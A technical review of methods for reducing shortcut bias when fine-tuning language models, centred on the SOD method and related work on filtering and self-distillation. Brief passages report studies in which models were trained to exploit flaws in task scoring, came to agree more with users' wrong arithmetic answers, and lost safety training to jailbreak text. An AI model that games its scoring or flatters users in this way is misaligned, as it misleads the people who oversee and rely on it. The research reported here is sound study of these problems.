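A model's preference for certain label words is often unrelated to the dataset's shortcut, but a model can also share the dataset's biases. In *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5.1 on 3,000 MNLI pairs in which the two sentences were very similar in meaning. Each of the three labels was correct for a third of the pairs, but the model answered "entailment" for 40.7% and "neutral" for 24.0%. On pairs with low similarity, the figures were 24.7% and 44.0%. This measures bias fairly directly, because the labels were balanced and harder examples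 alone wouldn't push the answers towards one label. GPT-5.1 would therefore partly support the shortcut if it were used as a reference for MNLI. The result doesn't show which stage of its training produced the bias.

They also wrote new pairs that combine five misleading cues. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 55.8% on these and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 61.1%. These scores are harder to interpret. In a third of the pairs, the first sentence describes someone with a unisex name, such as a plumber called Morgan, and the second refers to "he". The correct label is "neutral" because the first sentence doesn't say the person is a man. Someone who assumes "he" means Morgan would get all of these wrong and could score at most 67%, even without any other bias.

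Social stereotypes are a clearer case of a bias from pre-training. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report how often models prefer a stereotypical sentence to an opposite one, where 50% would show no preference. Llama 3 8B scored 67.7% before instruction tuning and 66.0% after. They trained a set of weight changes to remove the bias from the base model, and adding the same changes to the tuned model also lowered its score, to 50.8%. This suggests that the two versions share an underlying bias, so using the base model as a reference would do little to remove it.

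### Pre-training as a starting point

A pre-trained image classifier used as the reference can share the dataset's bias. CLIP learns from pictures and their captions, and it can classify a picture by choosing the caption that fits it best. A caption such as "a photo of a landbird" often accompanies a picture with land in the background, so CLIP may link the phrase with the land as well as the bird. *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the larger CLIP models on Waterbirds without fine-tuning. The model's accuracy was 88.6% on average but only 27.6% on the worst combination of bird and background. The plain fine-tuned network in *Just Train Twice* reached 72.6% on its worst group. The networks differ, so this comparison is rough, but CLIP's answers would clearly be a poor guide for avoiding this shortcut. The gap was much smaller on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond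 hair in photographs of celebrities. There, the same CLIP model scored 80.5% on average and 74.0% on the worst group.

A pre-trained model without the bias may not protect against it if used only as the starting point for fine-tuning. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue that pre-training helps a model extrapolate to kinds of input missing from the fine-tuning data, but doesn't remove biases in that data.

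They prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that all the fine-tuning inputs lie in a subspace W of the possible inputs, and that the loss has a minimum. Starting from weights w₀, gradient descent with a suitable step size ends at

ŵ = w* + (the part of w₀ perpendicular to W),

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. This happens because every update is a combination of training inputs and so stays within W. Pre-training therefore has a lasting effect only in directions in which the fine-tuning data don't vary.

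If every photograph in the fine-tuning data was taken by day, weights that affect only night photographs keep their pre-trained values. If most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors, but all four combinations occur, the data determine how much the model relies on the background, regardless of how much it did before.

The shortcut in CANARD has no exceptions, and the theorem has a different consequence there. Suppose a classifier has one feature for content and one for position, each either +1 or −1. If the two agree in every training example and the label matches them 95% of the time, the data determine only the sum of the two weights, which ends up at about 3. A model that starts with a weight of 1 on content and 0 on position finishes with about 2 on content and 1 on position.

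On test examples where the features agree, the model's probability for the answer the content supports rises from 73% to 95%. When the features disagree, the total is 1 − 0 before training and 2 − 1 after, so the probability stays at 73%. The CANARD results look similar, with a large gain on bias-aligned questions and a small one on the rest. The theorem doesn't describe real language models exactly, but it shows how a model can keep its earlier ability and still learn the shortcut.

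The theorem covers pre-training only as a source of starting weights. SOD also uses the earlier model's answers as training targets. These answers add examples where content and position disagree when they come from a distant sentence, but not when they come from one of the favoured sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested their claim on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one experiment, they tinted the training images so that the colour predicted the label, then tested the models on images where it no longer did. Pre-trained models did hardly any better on those test images than models trained from scratch that had the same accuracy on images where the tint still predicted the label. When the tint appeared only in the test images, pre-training helped substantially.

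Cohen-Wang and colleagues' CelebA experiment shows how pre-training can still be useful. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole dataset made it little more robust than models trained from scratch. The researchers then built a set of just 64 images, made up of photographs of women and copies edited to change only the hair colour. Fine-tuning the same model on this set gave high accuracy and much better results on the worst-performing group. The set contained no men, but the fine-tuned model extended what it had learned to them better than models trained from scratch did. The remedy worked because the researchers knew to make hair colour the only difference between the classes, and SOD is designed to work without that knowledge.

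### When fine-tuning overwrites an inherited bias

If the reference has a bias that the dataset lacks, fine-tuning may remove it. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, tested when this happens. They trained one network to recognise gender in CelebA photographs, which made it strongly sensitive to gender, and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubbiness. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rates between women and men. A false positive might be detecting earrings on someone who isn't wearing any.

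For seven of the attributes, the network that had learned gender ended up no more biased than the most biased of the other three, but it was more biased for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. The inherited bias lasted longer when the attribute was more strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were fewer fine-tuning images. The difference between the starting networks disappeared after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

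Changing the fine-tuning data had a large effect. In one test, only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes were women. A pre-trained network fine-tuned on data with the same imbalance had a false-positive difference of −0.46. Raising the women's share in the fine-tuning data to 30% reduced this to −0.27, while the area under the ROC curve (AUC) stayed at 0.88. At 40%, the difference was −0.05 and the AUC was 0.85.

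These results are for one type of image network, so the numbers may not carry over to language models. The conditions under which bias persisted are still worrying for SOD, which fine-tunes on 500 examples with a very strong correlation. SOD also trains on the reference answers throughout fine-tuning, so if the task labels begin to overwrite a bias of the reference model, those answers may partly restore it.

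### The scores of SOD's reference model

Before Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it, FlanT5-large had these scores on their ten combinations of task and dataset. The scores are accuracies for SNLI and QNLI (where the model must judge whether a sentence answers a question) and ROUGE-L for the rest.

| Task and dataset | Bias-aligned | Bias-conflicting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, SNLI | 77.5 | 79.0 | −1.5 |
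| Inference, QNLI | 90.3 | 88.3 | 2.0 |
| Answering questions, CoQAR | 47.4 | 39.8 | 7.6 |
| Answering questions, CANARD | 34.0 | 17.3 | 16.7 |
| Writing questions, CoQAR | 16.0 | 17.0 | −1.0 |
| Writing questions, CANARD | 17.9 | 17.1 | 0.8 |
| Replying from a document, Doc2dial | 23.9 | 13.7 | 10.2 |
| Choosing a reply, Mutual | 25.4 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| Summarising, CNN/DM | 22.3 | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| Summarising, Newsroom | 35.1 | 20.0 | 15.1 |

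In question answering on CANARD, the untuned model scores about twice as high when the answer is close to the previous one. The model may prefer sentences near the previous answer, or the questions may be easier. People often ask a direct follow-up about what they have just read, and a question that jumps to another part of the passage may be vaguer or need more of the conversation to understand. Human scores on both groups of questions would help separate these explanations, but Liu and colleagues don't report any.

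The results for writing questions seem to favour the second explanation. This task also uses CANARD and divides the examples by the same rule, but the difference almost vanishes. If the model generally preferred sentences near the previous answer, its questions should match the dataset's questions better when the dataset's questions are about nearby sentences.

However, ROUGE-L may miss even a strong position preference. It rewards words that two texts share in the same order, and questions about the same person share words even when they ask about different things. In the Gambhir example, the dataset's question is "What did Gautam Gambhir do as captain?" and the untuned model asks "Where was Gautam Gambhir born?" The second question is about a different sentence, but the name alone gives it a score of about 33, nearly twice the model's average.

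Another problem with the summarisation results is that Newsroom's difference of 15.1 points is probably a mixture of bias and easier examples. Liu and colleagues count a news article as bias-aligned if its correct summary closely resembles the opening of the article. Such a summary is easier to match word for word, because much of its wording is in the article. Even a model with no preference for openings would probably score higher on these articles. A model that copied the first sentence would also score higher, and the averages can't distinguish the two models.

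The published scores measure how well the untuned model did when the correct answer was at each position in the passage, but not how often its answers came from that position. A better test would record where the model's answers come from and compare that with where the correct answers are, as the GPT-5.1 experiment compared the model's answers with the true share of each label. Researchers could also move the sentence containing the answer elsewhere in the passage and repeat the question. Liu and colleagues list as a limitation that the reference answers "are still biased", and suggest looking for less biased models from other domains.

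### What "pre-trained" means for Flan-T5

FlanT5-large's instruction tuning was supervised, since it used existing datasets with their correct answers, although Liu and colleagues describe the model as pre-trained, with "unsupervised instruction-following fine-tuning". *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes the mixture of 1,836 tasks, which combines an earlier collection called Flan 2021 with two other large collections, P3++ and Super-Natural Instructions, and some data for reasoning, dialogue and programming.

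SOD's test material comes from eight datasets, and six of them are in this mixture, either directly or through their source. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, assembled Flan 2021 from 62 datasets, which include SNLI, QNLI, CNN/DM and Newsroom. They also include CoQA, which CoQAR extends, and QuAC, from which CANARD takes its conversations. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, lists e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations, among the sources in Super-Natural Instructions, so SNLI appears in a second form. Doc2dial and Mutual are not in Flan 2021, but they may be in the rest of the mixture, which is much larger.

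Instruction tuning normally uses only the training part of each dataset, so this overlap doesn't mean that the model had seen the test questions. But it does affect what the experiments can show. FlanT5-large had already learned from labelled examples of most of these tasks, and the original datasets are less skewed than the 500-example sets that Liu and colleagues selected from them. In CANARD's test set, for instance, 41% of the questions have answers outside the two favoured places. If QuAC's training data are similar, the reference model had already trained on many bias-conflicting examples with correct answers.

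SOD's gains may therefore come partly from preserving what the model learned from a more balanced version of the same data. That could still be useful, since a developer who downloads Flan-T5 doesn't have to supply that data. But the gains are weaker evidence that the method would work on a new task for which the reference model has seen no labelled examples.

A cleaner test could use a version of FlanT5-large trained without any inference, summarisation or conversational data as the reference. Wei and colleagues took a similar approach to evaluation, testing models on each type of task only after training them without any datasets of that type. But this version's answers might be much worse. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved performance on unseen types of task only in the largest models, and lowered it in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Longpre and colleagues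 got better results with T5 models of several sizes, whose scores on unseen tasks generally rose as the number of training tasks increased. FlanT5-large has less than a billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether this version would answer well enough to be worth imitating.

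## Producing reference answers and pruning the bad ones

An untuned model may be less biased than a fine-tuned one, but many of its answers are wrong, and some don't address the task. To prepare its second set of training targets, SOD therefore has the reference model, FlanT5-large, answer the training inputs, then prunes the results by discarding or altering answers that seem low-quality.

### Prompting the reference model

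Liu and colleagues use different prompts for different tasks. For answering questions, replying from a document and summarising articles, the prompt contains only an instruction and the input. For writing a question about a passage, they use several prompts, such as one for a "what" question, because one passage can support many good questions. For natural language inference, the prompt also includes several worked examples to help the model understand the task. The other tasks have longer inputs, which leave too little room for examples.

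These choices may affect bias as well as quality. Prompts for "who", "when" and "where" questions direct the model to different facts, so the questions may cover more of the passage even if the model tends to draw on its opening. But worked examples taken from the skewed training set could show the model the shortcut just before it answers, and Liu and colleagues don't say where theirs come from.

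### Four tests for text answers

When a reference answer is text, SOD uses four tests to decide whether to keep or drop it. It doesn't edit the answer, because editing could introduce new errors.

| Test | What it discards | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant | Answers that don't follow the instruction, such as a "who" question when the prompt asked for "what" (found by keyword) | Writing questions |
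| Dull | Stock answers that would fit any input (found by keyword) | Writing questions |
| Incoherent | Answers containing a word that the model itself found improbable | Writing questions |
| Unreliable | Answers that overlap too little with the correct answer | Answering questions, replying from a document, summarising |

Liu and colleagues illustrate the tests for written questions with a passage about the entertainer Red Skelton. In the passage, Skelton becomes the host of a radio show in 1938, and a radio advertising agent later recommends him to a client. The user has already asked whether Skelton was on the radio, and the answer was yes. The dataset's next question is "Did Red Skelton do ads on radio or shows?"

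The reference model produces four outputs. "Red Skelton worked on the radio" is non-compliant because it isn't a question. "What is the title of the passage?" is dull, and "When was Red Skelton advertising?" is incoherent. Only "Where did Red Skelton perform?" is kept, and it becomes a training target alongside the dataset's question.

The published definition of incoherence seems to contain a slip. It rejects an answer if the perplexity of any token falls below a threshold, and Liu and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. But the perplexity of a single token is 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so it can't be less than 1, and a low value means the token was likely. The rule makes sense if the threshold applies to p itself, so that one very improbable token is enough to reject a question.

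This makes longer questions more likely to fail. If each token has a 95% chance of passing, a 10-token question passes 60% of the time and a 20-token question 36%. The test could therefore favour short, generic questions, the kind the dullness test is meant to remove.

None of the three tests for written questions checks which part of the passage a question is about or how closely it resembles the dataset's question, so they don't directly penalise a question about a distant sentence.

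### Masking the correct class

For inference tasks, the reference model gives a probability to each possible label. Suppose it gives 0.7 to entailment, 0.2 to neutral and 0.1 to contradiction, and the correct label is entailment. SOD sets the probability of entailment to zero, then takes the most probable remaining label, neutral, as the reference answer and gives it a weight of 0.2 in that part of the loss.

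The reference answer for an inference example is therefore always a wrong label. Liu and colleagues argue that a reference answer equal to the correct label would add nothing to the task labels and would strengthen the bias. In a training set where the shortcut always works, plain fine-tuning pushes the probability of the shortcut's answer towards 1. The masked answer shifts some of that probability to the label that the untuned model ranked next.

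When the untuned model is wrong, the rule trains the new model towards a wrong answer, most strongly where the untuned model is most confident in that answer. If the correct label in the example above were neutral, the remaining probabilities would be 0.7, 0 and 0.1, and SOD would train the model towards entailment with a weight of 0.7. FlanT5-large was right on 77.5% of the bias-aligned test examples in SNLI. The training examples have the same skew, so its first choice is probably wrong on about a fifth of them.

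QNLI has only two labels, so masking the correct one always leaves the other, and the reference model affects only the weight of that second target. This is close to label smoothing, which gives each wrong label a small fixed share of the target. SOD did better than plain fine-tuning on QNLI's bias-conflicting examples, but Liu and colleagues didn't compare it with label smoothing. The gain could come from making the model less confident in general rather than from information in the reference model's outputs.

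### Training without pruning

Liu and colleagues also trained models on the unpruned reference answers, and on pruned answers from a smaller and a larger Flan-T5 model. The table gives the scores on bias-conflicting examples.

| Task and dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Own answers, unpruned | Own answers, pruned | Smaller model's answers | Larger model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, SNLI | 88.0 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 87.6 | 87.7 |
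| Inference, QNLI | 89.8 | 88.7 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 91.3 |
| Answering questions, CoQAR | 51.9 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 52.3 | 53.6 |
| Answering questions, CANARD | 20.8 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 19.9 | 22.4 |
| Writing questions, CoQAR | 17.2 | 18.0 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Writing questions, CANARD | 21.6 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Replying from a document, Doc2dial | 36.0 | 34.1 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 39.1 |
| Choosing a reply, Mutual | 38.9 | 36.7 | 53.0 | 45.1 | 52.7 |
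| Summarising, CNN/DM | 16.8 | 14.8 | 17.3 | 14.2 | 14.6 |
| Summarising, Newsroom | 19.8 | 20.2 | 21.3 | 20.3 | 20.2 |

Pruning changed the score in eight of the ten rows. In six of those eight, adding the untuned model's answers without pruning them gave a worse result than plain fine-tuning. The score on Mutual was 36.7 without pruning, compared with 38.9 for plain fine-tuning and 53.0 with pruning. On CNN/DM, the corresponding scores were 14.8, 16.8 and 17.3.

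Random errors in the reference answers should lower the scores on both bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. This happened on Doc2dial, where unpruned answers lowered the bias-aligned score from 38.7 to 32.6 and the bias-conflicting score from 36.0 to 34.1. On CNN/DM, unpruned answers lowered the bias-conflicting score by two points but barely changed the bias-aligned score (26.9 and 27.1). This would be expected if the untuned model's summaries relied on the openings of articles, as the training labels do.

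Pruning for overlap with the correct summary wouldn't remove such summaries, because the correct summaries in the training set also resemble the openings. Pruning may have helped on CNN/DM mainly by keeping reference answers so similar to the labels that training was close to plain fine-tuning. That would fit the final score, which is only half a point higher than plain fine-tuning's.

The large effect of pruning on Mutual is less certain than it looks. An earlier version of the paper, *Zero-Shot Position Debiasing for Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), reported 54.7 for plain fine-tuning, 53.5 with unpruned answers and 56.3 with pruned ones. Pruning added 2.8 points in that version and 16.3 in the later one. The inference scores also changed, and unpruned answers did worse than plain fine-tuning in only four of the eight comparisons in the earlier version. Both versions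 describe the same method, and neither explains why the scores changed.

### Answers from other models

Answers from the smaller model gave lower bias-conflicting scores than FlanT5-large's own answers in all ten rows. Answers from the larger model gave lower scores in seven, although most of the differences were under a point. The larger model's answers gave higher scores on QNLI, Doc2dial and question answering on CANARD, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' conclusion that using another model's answers always makes these scores worse. Both sets of answers still gave higher scores than plain fine-tuning in most rows.

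The smaller model probably gives worse answers, but this can't explain why the larger model's answers brought no overall improvement. Liu and colleagues suggest that another model draws on different knowledge, so its answers conflict more with what the trained model is learning from the labels.

Africa and Mani (2026) report a similar pattern in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored, then tried to reduce this behaviour by training it further on its own answers. Replacing some of these answers with ones from the original instruction-tuned 8B model reduced the behaviour more, whereas using answers from the stronger 70B model made the training less effective. How similar a reference model is to the trained model may therefore matter as much as how capable it is, although neither study shows why.

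### The problem with testing for overlap

Liu and colleagues drop a reference answer as unreliable if it overlaps too little with the correct answer. They reason that a question has one correct answer, so a very different reference answer probably gets the facts wrong. This is a sensible test of accuracy, but it works against the purpose of the reference answers.

Every correct answer in the CANARD training set comes from one of the two sentences the shortcut favours, so a reference answer from elsewhere in the passage will usually share few words with the correct one and fail the test. Suppose 59 of every 100 reference answers come from the favoured sentences, and the test keeps half of these but only a tenth of the rest. About 88% of the surviving answers would then come from the favoured sentences, and pruning would have removed most of the variety that the reference model was supposed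 to provide.

A better accuracy test wouldn't solve this problem. All the correct answers are in the favoured places, so a reference answer from anywhere else is almost certainly wrong, and the accurate ones repeat the shortcut. When the task is writing questions, however, a question about a distant sentence can be just as good as the dataset's. SOD's reasoning is most convincing for that task, where pruning doesn't use overlap with the label.

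For inference tasks, SOD masks the correct label because repeating it would strengthen the bias, but for question answering, summaries and replies, it keeps only the answers that resemble the label. The argument for masking seems to apply to these tasks too.

How much this matters depends on how strict the test is. In the Gaston example from CANARD, as Liu and colleagues print it, the sentences about the World Series and the hitting instructor share only "Gaston" and "a" in the same order, which gives a ROUGE-L score of about 0.16. If the test uses a similar measure, either sentence would pass as a reliable answer at a threshold of 0.1 or 0.15, even when the other was the correct one, but would fail at 0.2.

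A loose threshold might even help on Mutual, where the candidate replies to a conversation often share words. A wrong candidate from later in the list could pass the test and weaken the model's preference for early positions. Liu and colleagues don't report where in the list the surviving answers come from, which would be the most direct way to check this.

The gains on conversational question answering, the task with the clearest position shortcut, provide no evidence that pruning answers with the overlap test helps. The scores with and without pruning are identical on both CoQAR and CANARD, for both bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. If pruning had removed most of the answers, at least one of the four scores should have changed slightly. Perhaps the test removed nothing, or the experiment without pruning was never run separately for this task.

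Liu and colleagues also give two figures for the share of answers left after pruning. They describe choosing thresholds that keep about 20%, but later say that about 40% always remain, which they use to explain SOD's success with small training sets. With 500 training examples and one answer for each, 20% would leave 100 answers and 40% would leave 200. The figures may refer to different tasks, but they don't say so.

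The difference affects the strength of the second training signal. On CANARD, a reference answer gets 10% of the loss for its example. If the model trains on labels alone for examples whose reference answers fail the test, the remaining reference answers get only about 2% of the total weight when 20% are kept, or 4% when 40% are kept.

### Random and systematic errors

How much damage the surviving errors do depends partly on whether they follow a pattern. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which vary unpredictably from one item to the next, from systematic errors, which push the labels in a consistent direction. For example, a model makes random errors if it sometimes misreads an ambiguous text, and systematic errors if it always misclassifies a certain topic.

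Systematic errors can do much more harm than random errors at the same rate. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a small model on 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labelled. The small model chooses among listed options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Khan and Misri then changed some of the training labels and measured the loss of accuracy on 1,065 unaltered examples.

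| Labels changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 10%, to a random wrong option | −0.2 |
| 20%, to a random wrong option | −3.4 |
| 40%, to a random wrong option | −8.7 |
| 20%, to the option most easily confused with the correct one | −7.4 |

Khan and Misri found that changing 20% of the labels in a consistent way did almost as much damage as changing 40% at random. Unlike random errors, consistent ones follow a pattern that the model can learn. Each result comes from a single training run. They also used the test examples to decide which options were easily confused, and this may exaggerate the difference.

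The errors that language models actually make are often of the more harmful kind. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B label the semantic relationships in SemEval, a standard dataset, without any examples in the prompt. About half of its labels were wrong. The error rate varied greatly between classes, and the mistakes reflected how the classes were related. Three language models made similar patterns of mistakes.

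Changing the prompt sometimes changes which errors a model makes. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) compares prompts for finding and classifying names in text. On one dataset, the mix of missed names, false detections and wrong categories varied substantially with the prompt. On another, which has only two categories, missed names were the most common error under every prompt. SOD's varied prompts could therefore cancel some of the reference model's errors, but not those it makes whatever the prompt.

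### Filtering by confidence

SOD's overlap test needs the correct answers. Other methods filter a model's answers using only the model's own behaviour, and the simplest keeps the answers in which the model is most confident. *CARPRT* (2026), which studies image classification without labelled examples, found that confidence thresholds brought only small and inconsistent gains.

Africa and Mani prove when this kind of selection can reduce bias. Suppose a model produces several answers independently and only the highest-scoring one is kept. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s has a particular fault, such as following the shortcut. If η(s) rises with s, selection makes the fault more common, and the effect grows with the number of answers to choose from. If η(s) falls, selection makes the fault less common. If η(s) is constant, selection doesn't change how common the fault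 is.

Confidence therefore helps only if the model is less confident when it follows the shortcut. In the worst case, the model is always more confident in answers that follow the shortcut. If half of its answers do so, choosing the most confident of three answers would raise their share from 50% to 87.5%, since a different kind of answer would be chosen only when none of the three follows the shortcut. SOD's overlap test has a similar problem because it scores answers by their resemblance to a label that the shortcut also predicts.

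Africa and Mani also tested selection on models with a known shortcut. They fine-tuned models on restaurant reviews in which certain words, such as "ambiance", tended to appear with particular ratings, and reversed that relationship in the test data. The biased models then labelled new examples, and Africa and Mani trained them further on those labels. Their methods included choosing the most confident of three answers, keeping answers that agreed across several formats, and having the model revise its own drafts. Reliance on the shortcut fell in 50% of 173 runs, no better than chance.

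These models had already learned the shortcut when they produced the labels, whereas SOD uses answers from before fine-tuning. The experiment shows that filtering a biased model's answers is a poor substitute for starting with a less biased model. Selection can also make a consistent fault worse. Choosing the most confident answer increased agreement with users' incorrect answers to arithmetic problems by 4.2 points, but training on a single answer without selection left it almost unchanged.

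### Filtering by agreement

Another common method is to ask the model the same question several times and keep the answer that recurs. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) does this with prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. The model chooses a label for each prompt, and a label chosen for more than half of the prompts becomes a training target.

Voting is good at removing errors that a model makes only some of the time. *MILES* (2026) uses repeated answers from GPT-4.1-mini to create training labels, and the answers it kept for their agreement were more accurate than the full set on every benchmark. Some of the kept answers were still wrong, but training only on the correct ones did not clearly change the results on one mathematics test.

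Voting can't remove an error that the model makes every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to each question in GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the sets, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. Its most common answer was wrong in 52% of all sets, so strong agreement made an answer only slightly more likely to be right. Agreement was more informative for GPT-4.1-mini when it reasoned step by step. Its most common answer was then wrong in 28% of high-agreement sets, compared with 42% of all sets.

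Asking a different model is of limited help because both models can make the same mistake. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases, about twice the rate expected if each had chosen independently according to its own preferences. Khan and Misri face a related problem with their training data. They kept an example only if a second pass chose the intended label without seeing it. This removes many accidental mistakes, but not those that both passes make.

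Some methods discard an example when there is complete agreement on it. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) has a model write its own training problems and first checks that the model can reproduce each answer in a fresh context. It then removes the problems that the model being trained already answers correctly every time, because the model would learn little from them. This resembles SOD's masking rule for inference, which removes the part of the reference model's output that the labels already cover. SOD's overlap test, in contrast, treats agreement as a reason to keep an example.

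Agreement between repeated answers is more useful against a bias when the repeated questions vary the feature that causes it. Ding also changed the order of the options in 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer kept the same content across the different orders for only 35% of the questions. Much of its apparent confidence therefore depended on the position of the options, which repeating the questions in their original order would not have revealed.

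A similar check for CANARD could shuffle a passage's sentences and keep only the reference answers that don't change. This might catch a preference for the opening, although shuffling can also make pronouns and references to earlier events unclear. Someone would also have to suspect position in advance to choose this check, since rewording the question wouldn't expose the preference. Shuffling would also miss a preference for certain words.

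### Relabelling in several rounds

Other methods use patterns across the whole dataset to correct individual answers. Ye and colleagues train a classifier on a language model's labels and flag examples whose internal representations stay unusually far from their assigned label. They then take candidate replacements from the labels of similar, unflagged examples, and a second model refines these candidates during training. This method improved a BERT classifier's results by 7.21% on average when the original labels came from prompts without examples. It should work well when a wrong label is surrounded by correct ones, but less well when the language model makes the same mistake on a whole group of similar texts, because the neighbours will have the same wrong label.

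Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025), in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, correct for errors statistically. A language model first sorts texts into a supposedly positive pile and a supposedly negative one. Suppose that 80% of the texts in pile A are really positive, compared with 30% in pile B. If P and N are the average losses on truly positive and truly negative texts, then

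A = 0.8P + 0.2N and B = 0.3P + 0.7N.

Solving these gives P = 1.4A − 0.4B and N = 1.6B − 0.6A. A classifier can therefore train on an estimate of its true loss without anyone knowing which texts are in the wrong pile. It then sorts all the texts again, and the process repeats with what should be cleaner piles. Asano and colleagues add a correction to stop the subtracted terms from causing overfitting.

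Repeated relabelling worked on several tasks where simpler filtering failed. On Romanian satire and on judging whether answers were safe, keeping only high-confidence labels worked badly because the initial labels were too poor, but repeated relabelling still improved the results. Relabelling is less effective when the first labels are close to random, because the two piles then have nearly the same composition. It made little progress on detecting fake news, where the initial labels were about 60% accurate, but it improved labels for protein structures that started at about 55%.

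The subtraction also assumes that errors are random within each class, so that the positive texts in pile B are typical of positive texts in general. If the language model puts positive texts there because they share a misleading feature, the equations no longer hold, and the classifier can learn that feature as a sign of the negative class. The method can therefore remove a lot of random error but leave a systematic bias.

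The method also needs the true share of positive texts in each pile. Asano and colleagues used either the exact shares or estimates from 50 labelled examples, and they warn that the estimates may be wrong if those examples aren't representative. A developer using SOD has labelled examples, but they are all bias-aligned, so they would show the reference model's accuracy only when the shortcut works. Its accuracy when the shortcut fails can differ greatly. On CANARD questions, for instance, FlanT5-large scored about twice as high on the bias-aligned examples as on the others.

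## Reference answers written with the correct answer in view

SOD's reference model answers without access to the label, and pruning then discards most of its answers. The methods below instead put the labelled answer in the prompt and have the model restate it, or keep the model's answer only when it agrees with the label. Either way, most training inputs get a correct answer that is close to how the model already writes. These methods train on that answer in place of the label, whereas SOD trains on both.

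These methods were designed mainly to reduce forgetting, the loss of other abilities during fine-tuning. Whether they also weaken a shortcut depends on whether the dataset's bias is in the wording of the labelled answers or in the answers themselves.

### Rewriting the label

*Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). SDFT gives the model the task's instruction, the labelled answer and the request "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response." It then checks the response. For a maths problem, a program compares the final answer in the rewritten solution with the label. If they differ, SDFT uses the original labelled solution instead. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on the resulting answers in the ordinary way.

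Most of the experiments use Llama-2-7b-chat, an instruction-tuned model. In one, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned it on OpenFunctions, where the task is to turn a request into a correct software call. They then tested it on other tasks too.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFunctions (the trained task) | 19.6 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 29.4 | 21.5 | 29.1 |
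| HumanEval (programming) | 13.4 | 9.8 | 15.2 |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 66.0 | 35.5 | 67.7 |

The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of instructions on which GPT-4 prefers the model's response to one from an older OpenAI model. It fell further, to 23.4, after plain fine-tuning on GSM8K, but was 66.7 after SDFT on the same problems. Plain fine-tuning had probably led the model to answer all kinds of requests in the style of the maths solutions. SDFT preserved the model's safety training less well than its AlpacaEval score. When requests for harmful content came with text designed to defeat that training, the share of safe responses fell from 88.9% to 54.8% after plain fine-tuning on GSM8K, and to 65.6% after SDFT.

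Small models often make mistakes when they rewrite a correct answer. In *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that only about 60% of small Qwen models' rewritten answers were correct on average, even though the prompt contained the right answer. Some rewrites also left out the reasoning. Koh and colleagues instead use a somewhat larger model from the same family to rewrite the answers, and discard any rewrite whose final answer has changed. FlanT5-large might also be a poor rewriter, since its size is within the range of the models they trained, 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

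### Keeping the model's answer when it is right

Many questions have more than one acceptable answer. *Selective Self-Rehearsal* (Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone asking whether they need insurance to register a car in New York. The dataset's answer and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2's both amount to yes, with a short reason. But the model assigns its own wording a log probability of −2.4 and the dataset's −109.9. Training on the dataset's answer would change the model a great deal, even though it could already answer the question.

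Selective Self-Rehearsal avoids this by having the model answer every training input without access to the label. A larger language model then judges whether each answer is as good as the label. If it is, the answer becomes the training target, and otherwise the label does.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on conversations about documents, where the model had to answer from the document or say that the answer wasn't there. Mistral was already good at answering but often made something up when it should have declined. On MultiDoc2Dial, plain fine-tuning raised its accuracy at telling the two cases apart from 63.5% to 86.0%, and Selective Self-Rehearsal raised it to 83.4%. But Selective Self-Rehearsal caused much less forgetting, lowering the average score on four general benchmarks by 2.3 points, compared with 16.7 for plain fine-tuning.

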